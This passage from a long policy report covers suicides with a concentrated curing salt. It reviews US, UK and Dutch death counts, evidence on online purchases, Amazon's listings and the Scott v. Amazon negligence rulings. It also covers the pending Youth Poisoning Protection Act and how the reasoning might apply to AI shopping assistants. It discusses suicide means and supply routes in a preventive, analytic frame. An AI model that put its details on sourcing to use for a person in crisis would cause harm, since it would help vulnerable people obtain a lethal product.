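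| Khan and colleagues | Suicides, including a close chemical relative | 37 states and one territory, 2018–2020 | 260 |
| Mack and colleagues | Suicides under a wider code | Whole US, 2018–July 2023 | At least 768 |
| Bloom and colleagues | Suicides attributed by medical examiners | New York City and Onondaga County, 2000–2022 | 36 |

Adding these rows would count some people several times. A person who died in a hospital in the spring of 2020 could be in the five-year review and in the counts by Mudan and Lebin, Khan and colleagues, and Mack and colleagues. The rows also leave out different deaths. Khan and colleagues had no data from New York, so the 36 deaths there add to their 260 for the years that overlap, but the count by Mack and colleagues probably includes most of those 36. To get a reliable total, somebody would have to match the records person by person, as Bloom and colleagues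 did for two jurisdictions.

The sources agree that reported cases were rare or absent until about 2018, then rose quickly for several years. Poison centers also detected the rise early. The two NPDS reviews appeared in 2021, three years before Khan and colleagues published death data that ended in 2020. Poison-center records are therefore useful for spotting a new hazard, even if they are incomplete and a poor guide to the number of deaths.

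Other countries have also had trouble counting cases. In the UK, coroners who suspect the curing salt can send samples to a laboratory at Queen Mary University of London. Ho, Hobbs and colleagues (2026), in *BMJ Public Health*, report that the laboratory received 201 suspected cases between March 2019 and August 2024, including some from Ireland. Coroners allowed 164 of them to be used, and tests supported the suspicion in 87% of those. Cases increased each year, but coroners had learned about the laboratory largely by word of mouth, so some of the growth may reflect more testing. The total is still probably too low because coroners do not routinely order this test after a suspected suicide.

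The Dutch figures come from forensic doctors' reports. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Medische Zorg* (2024), a letter from the medical-care minister to the Dutch parliament, reports 172 suicides between 2015 and 2022 with what officials call "suicide powders". They were 1.7% of all suicides, a much larger share than in the US. The average age was 59, compared with 23 in Mudan and Lebin's American cases. The minister warned of an undercount because the standard report form has no required field for these powders, so a doctor who doesn't think of them may not record them.

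### Where people obtained the poison

All these sources have much less information about where the product came from. The 2009–2019 review has some only because it drew on the notes, which recorded an online purchase in roughly half of the 17 cases (eight or nine patients). The other patients did not necessarily buy the product elsewhere, since the notes may have omitted the source.

Mudan and Lebin could not repeat even that small count for 2020 to 2023 because they had no notes to read. They say the reasons for the increase are difficult to determine, but name online communities that promote suicide and easy access through online retailers as likely contributors. It is reasonable to infer from the product's availability that people bought it online, but Mudan and Lebin did not measure this.

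Others have stated the conclusion more firmly than their figures allow. A press release from the American Academy of Pediatrics (2025) said that young people typically buy these chemicals from online retailers. The underlying study used reviews of child deaths to compare 34 people aged 14 to 21 who died this way between 2018 and 2023 with 4,544 young people who died by suicide in other ways. The abstract covers age, ethnicity, mental health care, substance use and experience of maltreatment, but gives no figures on purchases.

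Death investigators may be better placed to find out. Bloom and colleagues report that investigators found a labeled product in 22 of the 36 New York cases. A label can lead to a seller, who has a record of the order. The study does not trace the products to order records, and nobody seems to have assembled such information for a whole country.

The natural toxins section of one American registry, the Toxicology Investigators Consortium, does record how patients obtained the poison, though for plants rather than the curing salt. The registry covers patients whom medical toxicologists have treated or advised on. In *Toxic plants used in suicide attempts are frequently purchased online*, Raymond-King, Aldy and colleagues (2025) reviewed its cases from March 2017 to December 2024. Of 42 people exposed to a toxic plant, ten had taken it with suicidal intent. Six of the seven adults among those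 ten had bought the plant online, and the seventh had grown it at home. One of the three children had also bought it online, and the other two had picked a plant outdoors.

Six out of seven is a high proportion, but the group is tiny, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to more than 99%. All the patients had also come to the attention of a toxicologist at one of the 39 participating centers, which may have made unusual poisonings more likely to enter the registry. And a high share for toxic plants would not carry over to bleach or painkillers. Most of the English patients studied by Brand and colleagues had used paracetamol they already had at home. The two results are consistent if people in a crisis mostly use what is in the house and turn to online sellers for things a house doesn't usually contain. If so, an online retailer or a shopping assistant has the most influence over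 access to unusual products, and much less over access to what people already have at home.

Researchers elsewhere have asked where poisons came from without separating online orders from other purchases. For a year from February 2022, the Dutch Poisons Information Center added questions about how young people had obtained the medicines they took. *Risk factors for deliberate self-poisoning among children and adolescents in The Netherlands* (Thoonen, Rietjens and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for 1,424 cases of deliberate self-poisoning. In the 867 cases that involved over-the-counter medicines or supplements, 26% of the patients had found the product at home or in the care facility where they lived, 10% had bought it, and the source was unknown for 64%. An Ethiopian hospital study, *Poisoning cases and their management in Amhara National Regional State, Ethiopia*, traced 55% of poisons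 to homes and 36% to shops, and reports no category for online sellers.

The Dutch study probably has many unknown answers because health professionals call the center for treatment advice, often while the patient is still being assessed, and where the tablets came from makes no difference to the treatment. Someone can usually find out where a poison came from, but the first call to a poison center is a bad time to ask. Brand and colleagues got answers because clinicians asked during a full assessment in the hospital.

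Even a good question about retailers would miss some transactions, because the powders also appear to change hands between private individuals, according to the Dutch minister's letter. To include these, "bought online" would have to cover purchases arranged by private message as well as orders from a store.

### What was for sale on Amazon

In an audit of Amazon's US site published in 2020, researchers spent ten months searching for every substance on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of extremely hazardous substances, which the agency maintains to help communities plan for chemical accidents. They found 79 of the 340, or 23%. Nearly a third of those 79 were eligible for Prime delivery.

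The researchers judged that 31 of the 79 products came in packs large enough for a single pack to be toxic. Amazon required a business account for only four of these, although requiring one would at least have put a check between the product and an ordinary consumer. The researchers recommended either removing the most dangerous products or limiting them to business customers, with advice from toxicologists.

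The audit is out of date, because listings change daily and Amazon's rules and legal exposure have changed since, partly through *Scott v. Amazon*. It also counted offers rather than purchases or poisonings, and a substance could be on sale for years without harming a customer. The agency's list was never meant for household safety, so it leaves out ordinary goods that poison people every day. The audit does show that a large retailer's own screening let through dozens of substances already on a public list of hazardous substances.

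Nobody appears to have repeated the search across the whole list. A later audit, the Zero Mercury Working Group's *Poisoning for Profit* (2025), covered only one type of cosmetic, to which some manufacturers add mercury, often illegally. The group campaigns against such products, so it has a stake in the result. It credits Amazon with a new approach in the US, including stricter requirements for outside sellers, after a legal settlement in California. But the products remained available through Amazon operations in more than 23 countries, according to the group's announcement, *Amazon's toxic double standard exposed*.

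People who buy those cosmetics want a beauty product, and the listings don't mention the metal, so their exposure is accidental. The audit suggests that a company can filter out a product in one country and leave it listed on its sites in others. An assistant that searches several national stores could therefore find the product for a buyer whose local store has filtered it out.

### What a record of an assistant's part would need

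None of the poison-center series described here records whether patients had consulted an AI assistant. The available evidence comes from individual stories, some of them encouraging. Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* describes a patient whom an AI platform advised to contact the poison help line, where a specialist could assess her circumstances. A useful record would need to cover cases like hers as well as cases of harmful advice.

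A simple yes-or-no question about AI would tell researchers very little. Because so many people use ChatGPT, many poisoned patients will have used an assistant recently for reasons unconnected with the poisoning. The record would have to follow the steps from an answer to a parcel:

| Question | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|
| What exactly was the product, including its form and concentration as labeled? | Whether a product-specific filter could have caught it |
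| Was it already at home? If not, did it come from a shop, an online store or a private seller, and when? | Whether the person bought it for the purpose, and how long they had it |
| Where did the person first hear of the substance? | Whether an assistant introduced it or the person already knew |
| Did an assistant name it, recommend a form, link to a seller or place the order? | Which step the assistant made easier |
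| Did the assistant warn, refuse or suggest getting help, and what did the person do next? | Whether the assistant did any good, or the person went elsewhere |
| Who supplied these answers, and did anyone see the conversation or the order? | How far to trust the record |

Each question also needs separate codes for "asked, but unknown" and "not asked". Without them, an empty field could mean either that no assistant was involved or that the specialist was too busy to ask. The Dutch form for forensic doctors has the same weakness, since a blank may mean only that the doctor never considered the powders.

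Asking all these questions about each of some two million exposures a year would be unrealistic. America's Poison Centers (2026), the centers' national association, now counts 53 centers rather than 55. The work would be manageable if it were limited to intentional cases involving a short list of purchasable hazards, and to accidents in which someone had followed online advice. For the curing salt, Mudan and Lebin found an average of fewer than 30 cases a year. A specialist could ask in a follow-up call after the emergency, or a hospital clinician could ask during the psychiatric assessment. The plant registry already collects this kind of detail on a small scale.

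For people who die, the information would have to come from medical examiners and coroners. In six of the New York cases, investigators found evidence that the person had researched suicide, including web pages left open on a screen. A conversation with an assistant could be similar evidence, and it would include both the person's questions and the assistant's answers. Reading it raises questions about the privacy of the dead person and the family. Poison centers can also contribute to such inquiries. The UK's National Poisons Information Service gave a coroner its data on exposures to the curing salt from 2018 to 2023, for an investigation into how to prevent further deaths.

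Assistants may also change the poison-center figures without changing the number of poisonings. The UK service reports that visits to its leaflets on medicines in pregnancy fell in 2024–25, and suggests that AI summaries in Google's search results may be the reason, since readers get an answer without clicking through. If people with a poisoning question ask an assistant instead of calling, some cases will not be recorded. These would probably be mild cases at first, because the parent of a well child is easier to reassure than a hospital doctor with a sick patient. The recorded cases would then look more serious on average, even if poisonings had not become more severe.

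Better records would still cover only people who came to harm or feared that they had. They would not include someone who asked an assistant about a hazardous product, read a warning and bought something safer, or someone whose crisis passed after a refusal. To estimate whether assistants raise or lower the risk, researchers would need to know how many people ask about such products and what answers they get, which is information held by the companies that run the assistants.

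## Scott v. Amazon and the duties of an online retailer

A company that learns its customers are using a product to harm themselves may have a legal duty to act. In *Scott v. Amazon*, the families of four people who died by suicide are suing the retailer over its sales of the curing salt. On February 19, 2026, the Washington Supreme Court allowed their negligence claims to go ahead.

The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss and did not decide whether Amazon was liable. At that stage, judges assume everything in the complaint is true and ask only whether any provable facts could entitle the plaintiffs to win. The account of the sales below therefore consists largely of allegations the families still have to prove.

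### The sales and the warnings

The four were 17, 18, 19 and 27 years old and lived in different states. Between March 2020 and May 2021, each ordered the curing salt from Amazon in a much purer form than the one used on meat. The families say this form has no legitimate household use and that Amazon sold it to anyone without checking their age.

The complaints give delivery dates, which help show whether the wait for a parcel protects people. Three of the four people died within five days of delivery. The fourth had the product for about ten weeks and, according to her family, seemed to be doing well in the weeks before she died, so the wait for delivery gave her no lasting protection. The families also say that after taking the product, all four sought help or otherwise showed that they wanted to survive.

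The Washington Supreme Court's lead opinion in *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (Whitener, 2026) summarizes what the families say Amazon knew. Bereaved parents began contacting Amazon's customer service in 2018. Members of Congress later wrote to the company about the suicides. On March 17, 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Amazon and one supplier that the supplier's product was mislabeled and that people had used it for suicide. The supplier immediately withdrew it from Amazon and its own website, but Amazon kept selling other brands until at least October 2022.

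Three of the four had already died when the FDA sent its letter. The 17-year-old ordered two months after it and bought a different brand. The letter is therefore strong evidence of what Amazon knew in that case. It is no evidence in the other three, so those families have to rely on earlier warnings, such as the parents' complaints. They also cite a rise in poison-center cases from 2019, but the first reviews of those cases were not published until 2021.

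The two sides also disagree about the labels. The Court of Appeals said both brands carried explicit warnings that the product was dangerous and toxic. The families reply that the labels did not make clear how deadly the product was, and that Amazon cropped one product photograph so that shoppers could not see the warnings.

### Why one court dismissed the claims and another revived them

Trial judges refused to dismiss the families' two lawsuits in December 2022 and June 2023. Amazon appealed, and in November 2024 the Court of Appeals ordered both dismissed. Reuters (2026) reported that all nine justices of the state supreme court then rejected that decision.

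The main claims fall under the Washington Product Liability Act of 1981, which replaces ordinary negligence suits over harm from products. Under the Act, a manufacturer can be liable if its product is not reasonably safe, while a seller is liable for its own negligence, for breaking an express warranty, or for deliberately misrepresenting or hiding facts about the product. The Act does not define negligence, so courts use the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case. A plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that someone was harmed, and that the breach was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to count legally.

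Amazon argued that a seller cannot be negligent unless the product is defective, and that this product was not. The Court of Appeals dismissed the families' case but rejected this argument. Its opinion, *Ruth Scott, V. Amazon.com, Inc* (Hazelrigg, 2024), found no such requirement in the text of the Act. A store can therefore be negligent in how it sells a product even if the product matches its label.

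Both courts also agreed that Amazon owed its customers a duty of reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable consequences of its acts, but they disagreed about how far that duty extends. Hazelrigg held that it does not include protecting people from harm they inflict on themselves. Whitener treated the limit as a question of foreseeability and left a jury to decide whether suicide was a foreseeable result of selling the curing salt to these four people.

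Causation was the hardest step for the families. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, and Washington's courts had long treated suicide as one. In the leading case, from 1930, a taxi had badly injured a man who later died by suicide, and his widow sued the cab company. The court ruled against her because she could not show that his injuries had left him delirious or subject to an uncontrollable impulse.

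Whitener left that decision in place but contrasted it with a 1971 case in which a hospital already knew that a patient was at risk of suicide. The hospital's duty to that patient included preventing suicide, which is not an ordinary risk of careless driving. Because the families allege that Amazon knew of the risk before the sales, the court would not rule out liability at this stage.

The comparison is imperfect because the hospital knew about one particular patient, whereas most of the allegations against Amazon are that it knew some buyers were using the product for suicide, without knowing which ones. A jury could find that knowledge sufficient, since a store can stop selling a product without identifying anyone, but the hospital case does not establish that it is.

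Other justices wanted to go further. Justice Mungia would have abandoned the suicide rule altogether. He reasoned that a person who sees no other escape from overwhelming pain acts under duress, and that the law does not regard such acts as voluntary. He added that the rule comes from a time when plaintiffs who were even slightly at fault recovered nothing. Under a 1973 law, a person's own fault now reduces the damages instead of ruling them out. Justice Gordon McCloud agreed with most of this but objected to replacing one blanket rule with another. She would let a jury decide in each case whether a suicide was a superseding cause.

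| Question | Court of Appeals, 2024 | Washington Supreme Court, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the product be defective? | No | Not directly addressed, but the court required no defect |
| Did Amazon owe its customers reasonable care? | Yes | Yes |
| Did that care extend to suicide? | No | A jury must decide |
| Does suicide rule out liability? | Yes, in these circumstances | Not automatically |
| Outcome | Claims dismissed | Claims proceed, with no finding of liability |

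### Amazon's objections

Amazon argued that it had no duty because the danger was obvious or known. Someone who buys a poison to die presumably knows that it is poisonous, and Washington courts have held that nobody has to warn of an obvious danger. Whitener answered that misuse by the buyer does not cancel the seller's duty, though Amazon can still raise that misuse as a defense at trial, where the argument may be more likely to succeed.

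Another objection was that no principle determines how many misuses should oblige a retailer to stop selling a product. Amazon warned that a store could face liability after hearing of a single case, and that juries would decide which well-made products people may buy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, took a similar position. According to its *Scott v. Amazon.com*, the Chamber's brief urged the court to reject liability when customers deliberately misuse a product against the manufacturer's warning.

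Whitener replied that Amazon was overstating the effect of a refusal to dismiss. That is correct as a matter of procedure, but it does not settle which products the duty covers. Retailers also sell painkillers and cleaning products, knowing that some customers use them for self-harm. The allegations suggest a possible limit, since they involve both repeated warnings and a product with no household use. Mungia included that limit by confining the duties he described to sellers of "this sort of product". The lead opinion contains no such test, so a retailer cannot tell from it whether the same duty would apply to paracetamol.

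It is also unclear what a careful retailer should have done. Amazon could have stopped selling the product to consumers, required a business account, checked ages or displayed better warnings. Justice González wrote that a seller is at least negligent if it learns that vulnerable people are using a dangerous product and keeps selling it without taking reasonable steps to prevent that use. He did not say which steps would be enough.

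### The federal case and a contrary ruling in Alabama

Two other families had brought similar claims in federal court. A trial judge dismissed them in 2023, partly because the product was not defective. The federal appeals court for the western states heard the case in December 2024, then put it on hold until the Washington Supreme Court had ruled. Its decision came on March 12, 2026.

In *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel reinstated the claims. The judges read the two Washington opinions together to mean that a seller's liability does not depend on a defect, and held that duty, breach and causation all raised questions of fact. They expressed no view on whether the claims would succeed. The decision is unpublished, so it generally does not bind later cases.

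The Ninth Circuit said more than the state court about whether a warning could have made a difference. The families allege that one of the two people who died had ruled out other methods because they would be too painful, so a jury could find that an adequate warning would have dissuaded her. This allegation concerns only one person, but it is a reason to doubt that a warning is useless to someone who already intends to die.

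The families also claimed that Amazon hid information by deleting customer reviews that warned about the product. The trial judge held that this claim was barred by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over content posted by others. The families did not contest that ruling on appeal, so the Ninth Circuit left it in place without examining it. The Ninth Circuit sent their other allegations of deliberate concealment back to the trial court.

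The families' law firm has brought ten lawsuits over 28 deaths since February 2022, according to C.A. Goldberg's *Landmark Appeal in Amazon Suicide Cases*. EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows “Suicide Kit” Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026) reports that the lawsuits that were on hold can now proceed.

Other states do not have to follow Washington. Fisher (2026) reported in early December, in *No liability for selling preservative, aka 'suicide powder'*, that the Alabama Supreme Court had ruled out lawsuits against a company that once sold the same chemical. Similar deaths can therefore lead to a trial in one state and no case in another.

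### Recommendations as a ground of liability

Besides objecting to the sale, the families say that Amazon's website automatically showed people who looked at the curing salt other items that would help them use it for suicide, and sent them reminder emails advertising the products. They also say that the search box suggested adding the word "suicide" when shoppers typed the chemical's name.

These allegations matter because they accuse Amazon of promoting a dangerous combination, not merely stocking a product. According to *Wash. Justices Doubt Amazon's Stance On Chemical Suicides* (Riley, 2025), the justices suggested at the September 2025 hearing that the alleged promotion strengthened the families' case. Whitener's opinion lists the recommendations among the practices that allegedly increased the risk. González saw no difference between recommending the items together online and putting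 them side by side on a shelf. He wrote that a jury could find the conduct reckless or even intentional if the families prove their allegations.

The shelf comparison is persuasive about the effect on a shopper but less so about intent. A shop assistant chooses what goes on a shelf, but a "Frequently bought together" list can arise from earlier customers' purchases without any employee choosing the combination. That makes deliberate promotion harder to prove, at least until somebody tells the company what its lists contain, because leaving them unchanged after that is a human decision.

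A harmful combination of products could also be a warning. If many customers buy the same unusual set of items, the pattern may show how they are using the main product. A retailer could look for such patterns across all its sales without investigating individual customers.

The families would still have to show that the recommendations contributed to these particular deaths. According to the complaints, two of the four also bought an item of a recommended kind on the same day as the curing salt. They may have followed a recommendation, or they may have read about the item elsewhere and searched for it. Amazon's click records could help show which. Hazelrigg notes that neither lawsuit alleges that any of the four bought another of the recommended items, so the recommendation of that item may have had no effect on them.

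### What a retailer can know about its buyers

The Court of Appeals dismissed the case partly on the ground that Amazon never met its customers. It contrasted them with the customer in a 1982 case, in which a gun shop's owner put a rifle and ammunition within reach of a visibly drunk man who then shot his wife. An online store cannot observe a buyer in this way. The court added that many suicidal people hide their intentions even from those who know them best, so an online seller could not be expected to detect the risk.

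The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, DC, disputed this picture in a brief supporting the families. *Electronic Privacy Information Center Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs-Petitioners* (2025) describes how Amazon records searches, clicks, time spent on a page and when a cursor hovers over the "add to cart" button. From this and from data it buys, Amazon can infer a customer's age, income and family ties, and which website the customer came from. EPIC concludes that when someone reaches a product page, Amazon often knows "why they are likely there". It argues that a company that uses this knowledge to sell more should not be able to plead ignorance when a customer comes to harm.

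The brief makes a good case that Amazon knows a great deal about its customers, but it offers no evidence that the data can identify suicidal buyers accurately. A customer's age and browsing history do not establish that they intend to die. Most of the buyers a detector flagged might not be suicidal, as in the earlier example of 10,000 questioners.

Another objection is privacy, because Amazon would have to analyze its customers' behavior for signs of suicidal thoughts and keep some record of the result. That record would be among the most sensitive a store could hold, and it could leak, be wrong or reach the police. People who suspected this monitoring might also stop searching for books about depression or for other help. EPIC does not ask Amazon to collect more data, and it criticizes how much the company already collects. But a legal duty based on everything a company could infer might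 encourage another company to watch its customers more closely, or to avoid learning anything that could later count against the company.

A product-specific filter avoids most of this difficulty, and the warnings the families describe had already identified the product to restrict. EPIC itself notes that in August 2019, after *The Wall Street Journal* identified 4,152 listings for items that federal agencies had declared unsafe, banned or mislabeled, Amazon removed or reworded more than 2,300 of them within hours. Whitener's opinion likewise relies on what Amazon allegedly knew about the product and its use, and does not discuss customer profiles.

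Mungia came closer to EPIC's position. He relied on negligent entrustment, the rule behind the gun-shop case, which makes a supplier liable for giving something dangerous to a person it has reason to know will probably misuse it. He thought the supplier did not have to see the person's vulnerability directly. He also thought the families had alleged enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but he did not explain how an online store would distinguish a vulnerable buyer from other buyers.

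### Whether the reasoning reaches an AI assistant

The ruling applies most easily to a shopping assistant that a retailer runs on its own site. The retailer is still the seller, and an assistant that suggests a second item in a chat serves the same purpose as the recommendation list. Nothing in the opinion indicates that recommending the item in conversation would reduce the retailer's duty of care.

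The case is harder when an independent assistant places an order with someone else's store. The merchant owns the product, takes the money and ships the parcel, so the assistant's developer could deny being a "product seller" under the Act. A family might then sue for ordinary negligence, since Whitener describes reasonable care as a duty that everyone owes. The developer could reply that the Act replaces ordinary negligence in product cases, including those about marketing. Neither court had to consider that argument. Negligent entrustment might fit better, because it covers anyone who supplies a dangerous thing "directly or through a third person". However, it is also undecided whether an agent that submits an order supplies the product.

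An assistant that links to a product recommends it but does not sell it. The closest precedent is the claim about Amazon's recommendations, but Amazon was both recommending the extra items and selling the main one. The court did not say whether a recommendation alone would be enough for liability. If it were, search engines and product reviewers could be liable too. A developer might also invoke Section 230, which raises the question of whether text written by an assistant is someone else's content. A link to a merchant's listing is partly the merchant's content and partly the assistant's, since the merchant wrote the listing and the assistant chose to show it.

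The court's holding concerns the consequences of selling a substance, and naming one is the furthest from that. Encyclopedias, safety leaflets and news reports all name dangerous chemicals. Neither court discussed free speech, which would be a central issue in any attempt to hold a developer liable for accurate information. *Scott v. Amazon* therefore offers little guidance on whether the law would provide a remedy if an assistant told a person in crisis about a method they did not know.

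A developer may be further from the sale than Amazon was, but it may know more about the buyer. The Court of Appeals excused Amazon partly because an online order did not reveal the customer's state of mind. A user may tell an assistant outright that they want to die and then ask where to buy something. That warning is at least as clear as the drunkenness of the man in the gun shop, and a developer whose assistant then supplied a link would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable. The privacy objection is also weaker, because the assistant can respond to what the user has just said without consulting a profile. The objection would still apply if the developer stored the disclosure and used it to judge later, unrelated purchases.

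When the user discloses nothing, the developer's position is more like Amazon's and depends on what the developer knows about the product. After years of lawsuits and published case reviews, no large developer could plausibly claim to be unaware of the risk from the curing salt. A developer could plausibly be unaware of the risk from a chemical that had only just come into use for self-harm, and the court did not specify how actively a company must look for new hazards.

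Someone who unknowingly bought a poisonous product on an assistant's advice and was poisoned by it would avoid some of the obstacles the four families faced. The suicide rule would not apply because the buyer did not intend the harm, and the developer could hardly argue that the buyer knew of the danger. A plaintiff would still have to show that the developer owed a duty for its assistant's advice, which a case about a retailer does not decide.

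The case suggests that a developer can best reduce its legal risk by being strictest about links and orders. Refusing to discuss the product at all would be a poor way to follow the ruling, because the families also complain that Amazon failed to tell its customers how dangerous the product was.

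## Laws that restrict the sale of a single chemical

A legislature can name a chemical and state who may sell it and to whom, so that retailers know in advance which products they should stop selling. *Scott v. Amazon* does not provide that guidance. The Youth Poisoning Protection Act, the federal bill on the curing salt, sets out such a restriction in about two pages, and its effect depends on a few definitions.

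### What the federal bill would ban

The U.S. Senate's *Youth Poisoning Protection Act* (S. 289, 2026) would make any consumer product with a high concentration of the curing salt a "banned hazardous product" under the Consumer Product Safety Act. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces that law, can normally ban a product only after a long rulemaking, in which it must find that no safety standard would protect the public well enough. The bill skips that process. Nobody could make such products for sale, import them, or sell them, in a shop or online. The ban would cover sales to adults as well as young people, but it would not punish anyone for buying or owning the products.

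A "high concentration" is 10% or more by weight. According to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's report on the bill, *Youth Poisoning Protection Act* (2025), people who cure meat at home generally use mixes that contain 6.25%, so they could still buy them. The threshold also exempts products with small residues of the chemical, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's report on a nearly identical House bill, also titled *Youth Poisoning Protection Act* (2025). The House committee knew of no consumer product that needs a concentration above the threshold.

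The next clause exempts commercial and industrial uses in which the concentrated chemical does not customarily go to consumers, such as making dyes and preventing corrosion. It also exempts anything that federal law classes as a drug, medical device, cosmetic or food. The House committee adds that businesses, schools and universities could still buy the chemical, although the bill does not mention schools or universities.

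The Youth Poisoning Protection Act also does not require sellers to verify buyers or include a procedure for doing so. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsored the House bill, told colleagues that it would restrict sales to businesses with a verified use (Congressional Record, *Youth Poisoning Protection Act*, 2025), but each seller would have to decide how to tell a business from a consumer.

The food exemption creates more uncertainty because preserving food is the chemical's main household use. The Congressional Budget Office's *Commerce Legislation* (2025) interprets the ban as not applying to food preservation, and the House committee says the ban would not cover food additives regulated under food law. A seller might therefore argue that a highly concentrated product is exempt because its label describes it as a meat preservative. Accepting that argument would defeat the bill's purpose,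 and the Food and Drug Administration could still act against the product under food law. But the bill's text does not rule the argument out, so a regulator or court would have to reject it.

The last clause delays the ban until 90 days after the bill becomes law. This gives sellers time to remove listings and dispose of stock, but it also lets them keep selling the product until then.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the government to spend $2 million on the ban between 2025 and 2030. It says only that the cost to businesses would not exceed $206 million, the level at which Congress treats a mandate on the private sector as expensive. The actual cost is probably far lower, because the consumer market is small, some states have already restricted sales, and the large online retailers had removed the product before the Senate committee reported. Among ordinary users, only the few who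 want the concentrated form for a hobby or a household job would be worse off.

### Why the bill is not yet law

Both chambers of Congress have passed a ban, but in separate bills. The U.S. House passed the *Youth Poisoning Protection Act* (H.R. 1442) on April 29, 2025. The vote was 378 to 42, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill. The bill then went onto the Senate's calendar, but the Senate passed its own bill, S. 289, on August 3, 2026, instead of voting on the House's. The two bills are nearly identical in wording, but neither can go to the president until both chambers have passed it.

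The difference explains some contradictory statements from that week. In *Duckworth-Led Bipartisan Legislation to Prevent Youth Suicide Passes Senate* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026), Duckworth, the bill's sponsor, correctly says that it still has to reach the president, and a co-sponsor calls it "one step closer" to becoming law. A bereaved mother and the families' attorney call it a law in the same release. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *AFSP Statement on Congressional Passage of the Youth Poisoning Protection Act* (Stine, 2026) congratulates Congress on passing the bill and urges the president to sign it.

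At the start of September, OurCongress' *Youth Poisoning Protection Act*, a page based on official records, still listed the bill's latest action as "Held at the desk", meaning the House had received S. 289 but had neither sent it to a committee nor voted on it. No House vote or presidential signature appears to have followed by early December.

For the bill to clear Congress, the House would have to pass S. 289 unchanged or the Senate would have to pass H.R. 1442 before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when unfinished bills expire. An earlier version expired this way after the House approved it by 376 votes to 33 in May 2024. Even if the president signed the current bill on December 31, 2026, sales would remain legal under federal law until March 31, 2027.

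### Age limits, reports and licenses

Other governments have chosen rules that leave the product on sale to some members of the public.

New York sets a minimum age for buyers, which sellers must enforce. Adults with an ordinary use can still buy the product if they prove their age, but many of the people at risk are also adults. In *Scott v. Amazon*, a minimum age of 18 would have stopped one of the four sales, and a minimum of 21 would have stopped three. An age limit also depends on a reliable age check, and a box that the buyer ticks is a very weak one. If an AI agent places the order with a parent's saved card, the payment shows that an adult holds the account, but not who asked for the product.

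California has a separate law on the chemical. State sales laws also put the duty on the seller, but which law applies depends on the delivery address, so a national retailer has to know where a parcel is going as well as what is in it. The burden on ordinary users depends on which concentrations and buyers each state exempts. Some retailers may find it simpler to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, which would extend that burden to customers in states with no such law.

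The UK's Poisons Act 1972 divides dangerous chemicals into "regulated" and "reportable" substances. A member of the public needs a Home Office license to buy, possess or use a regulated substance, and the seller must check the license. Buyers need no license for a reportable substance, but sellers must report suspicious transactions, thefts and significant losses to the authorities within 24 hours. A transaction might be suspicious if the buyer cannot explain what the product is for. The curing salt has been a reportable substance.

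| Rule | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Cost to people with ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | Manufacturers and sellers | A consumer product at 10% or more | They lose the concentrated form |
| Age limit, as in New York | Sellers | The buyer's age | Adults must prove their age |
| UK reporting duty | Sellers | A suspicious order, theft or loss | Questions, and sometimes a mistaken report |
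| UK license | Buyers, and sellers who check the license | Any purchase of a regulated substance | An application, a fee and a wait |

The reporting duty burdens most customers less than the other rules do. Unlike a ban, it may allow someone to reach a buyer in time, if the seller reports a worrying order before the parcel arrives. But the duty works like a person-based filter, since it depends on the seller noticing something wrong with a particular buyer. A pharmacist or a specialist supplier who talks to customers may notice, but an online store usually will not, as the Court of Appeals said of Amazon. A mistaken report may also send the police to the home of someone who bought the chemical to make sausages.

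A license shifts the burden to the buyer, who has to apply even if nothing about the purchase is suspicious. For a person in a short crisis, the wait is itself a form of means restriction. Licensing is a reasonable requirement for a product with almost no household uses, but a heavy one for a product with many.

### Whether buyers moved to other sellers

Amazon and several other large marketplaces stopped selling the concentrated curing salt to home consumers before Congress had passed a law restricting it. Sales could still shift to smaller or foreign sellers.

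There is evidence of other sellers, but not of how many buyers moved to them. Trahan told the House that some websites kept selling to people in crisis after the retailers her office had approached limited their sales. A release about the bill, republished by Capitol Releases, mentions a Canadian whom police arrested in May 2023 and charged over packages sent to more than 40 countries, including the UK. Neither source compares sales before and after the large marketplaces withdrew, and the cross-border trade could have started before then and served different customers.

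The case shows a limit of national sales laws. A British reporting duty does little when a seller in Canada ignores it, and an American ban would have the same problem. It would make the import illegal, but customs officers would still have to find a small parcel among millions.

The effect of a retailer's withdrawal depends on its share of sales and on how many of its customers give up on buying. Suppose, with invented figures, that one marketplace accounts for 70% of purchases by people at risk. If half of those buyers go elsewhere after it withdraws, total purchases fall by 35%. If nine in ten go elsewhere, they fall by 7%. Displaced buyers may also end up with a worse seller, one that knows why they are buying and encourages them. But finding such a seller takes time and effort, which will stop some people.

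US poison-center cases fell from 2022 to 2023, after Amazon's withdrawal, but the fall was small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 54% fall to a 20% rise.

The comparison has other problems besides chance. It starts from the highest year in the series, and the year after a peak is often lower regardless of any intervention. Retailers withdrew the product at different times, while publicity, state laws and doctors' familiarity with the poisoning were also changing. People who had already bought the product still had it, so cases could continue for months after the last sale.

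The numbers are compatible with the withdrawals having had a large benefit or none. A useful evaluation would combine several years of monthly deaths from medical examiners' records with the date each major retailer stopped selling the product and where each person who died had obtained it. If deaths involving recent purchases from the withdrawn listings disappeared while those involving other sellers held steady, that would be good evidence that the withdrawals helped without shifting purchases to other sellers. Researchers would also have to check for substitution.

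### Definitions that a computer can apply

Online stores, and AI assistants that search across them, cannot have a lawyer review every listing. Software has to apply the law to product data, so the law's wording must correspond to facts in that data. The federal bill involves four tests, which become harder to automate as they move from the chemical to the purpose of the sale.

| Test | What the bill specifies | Data that software needs | Remaining doubt |
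|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | One named chemical | A chemical registry number | Listings that omit or misstate the ingredient |
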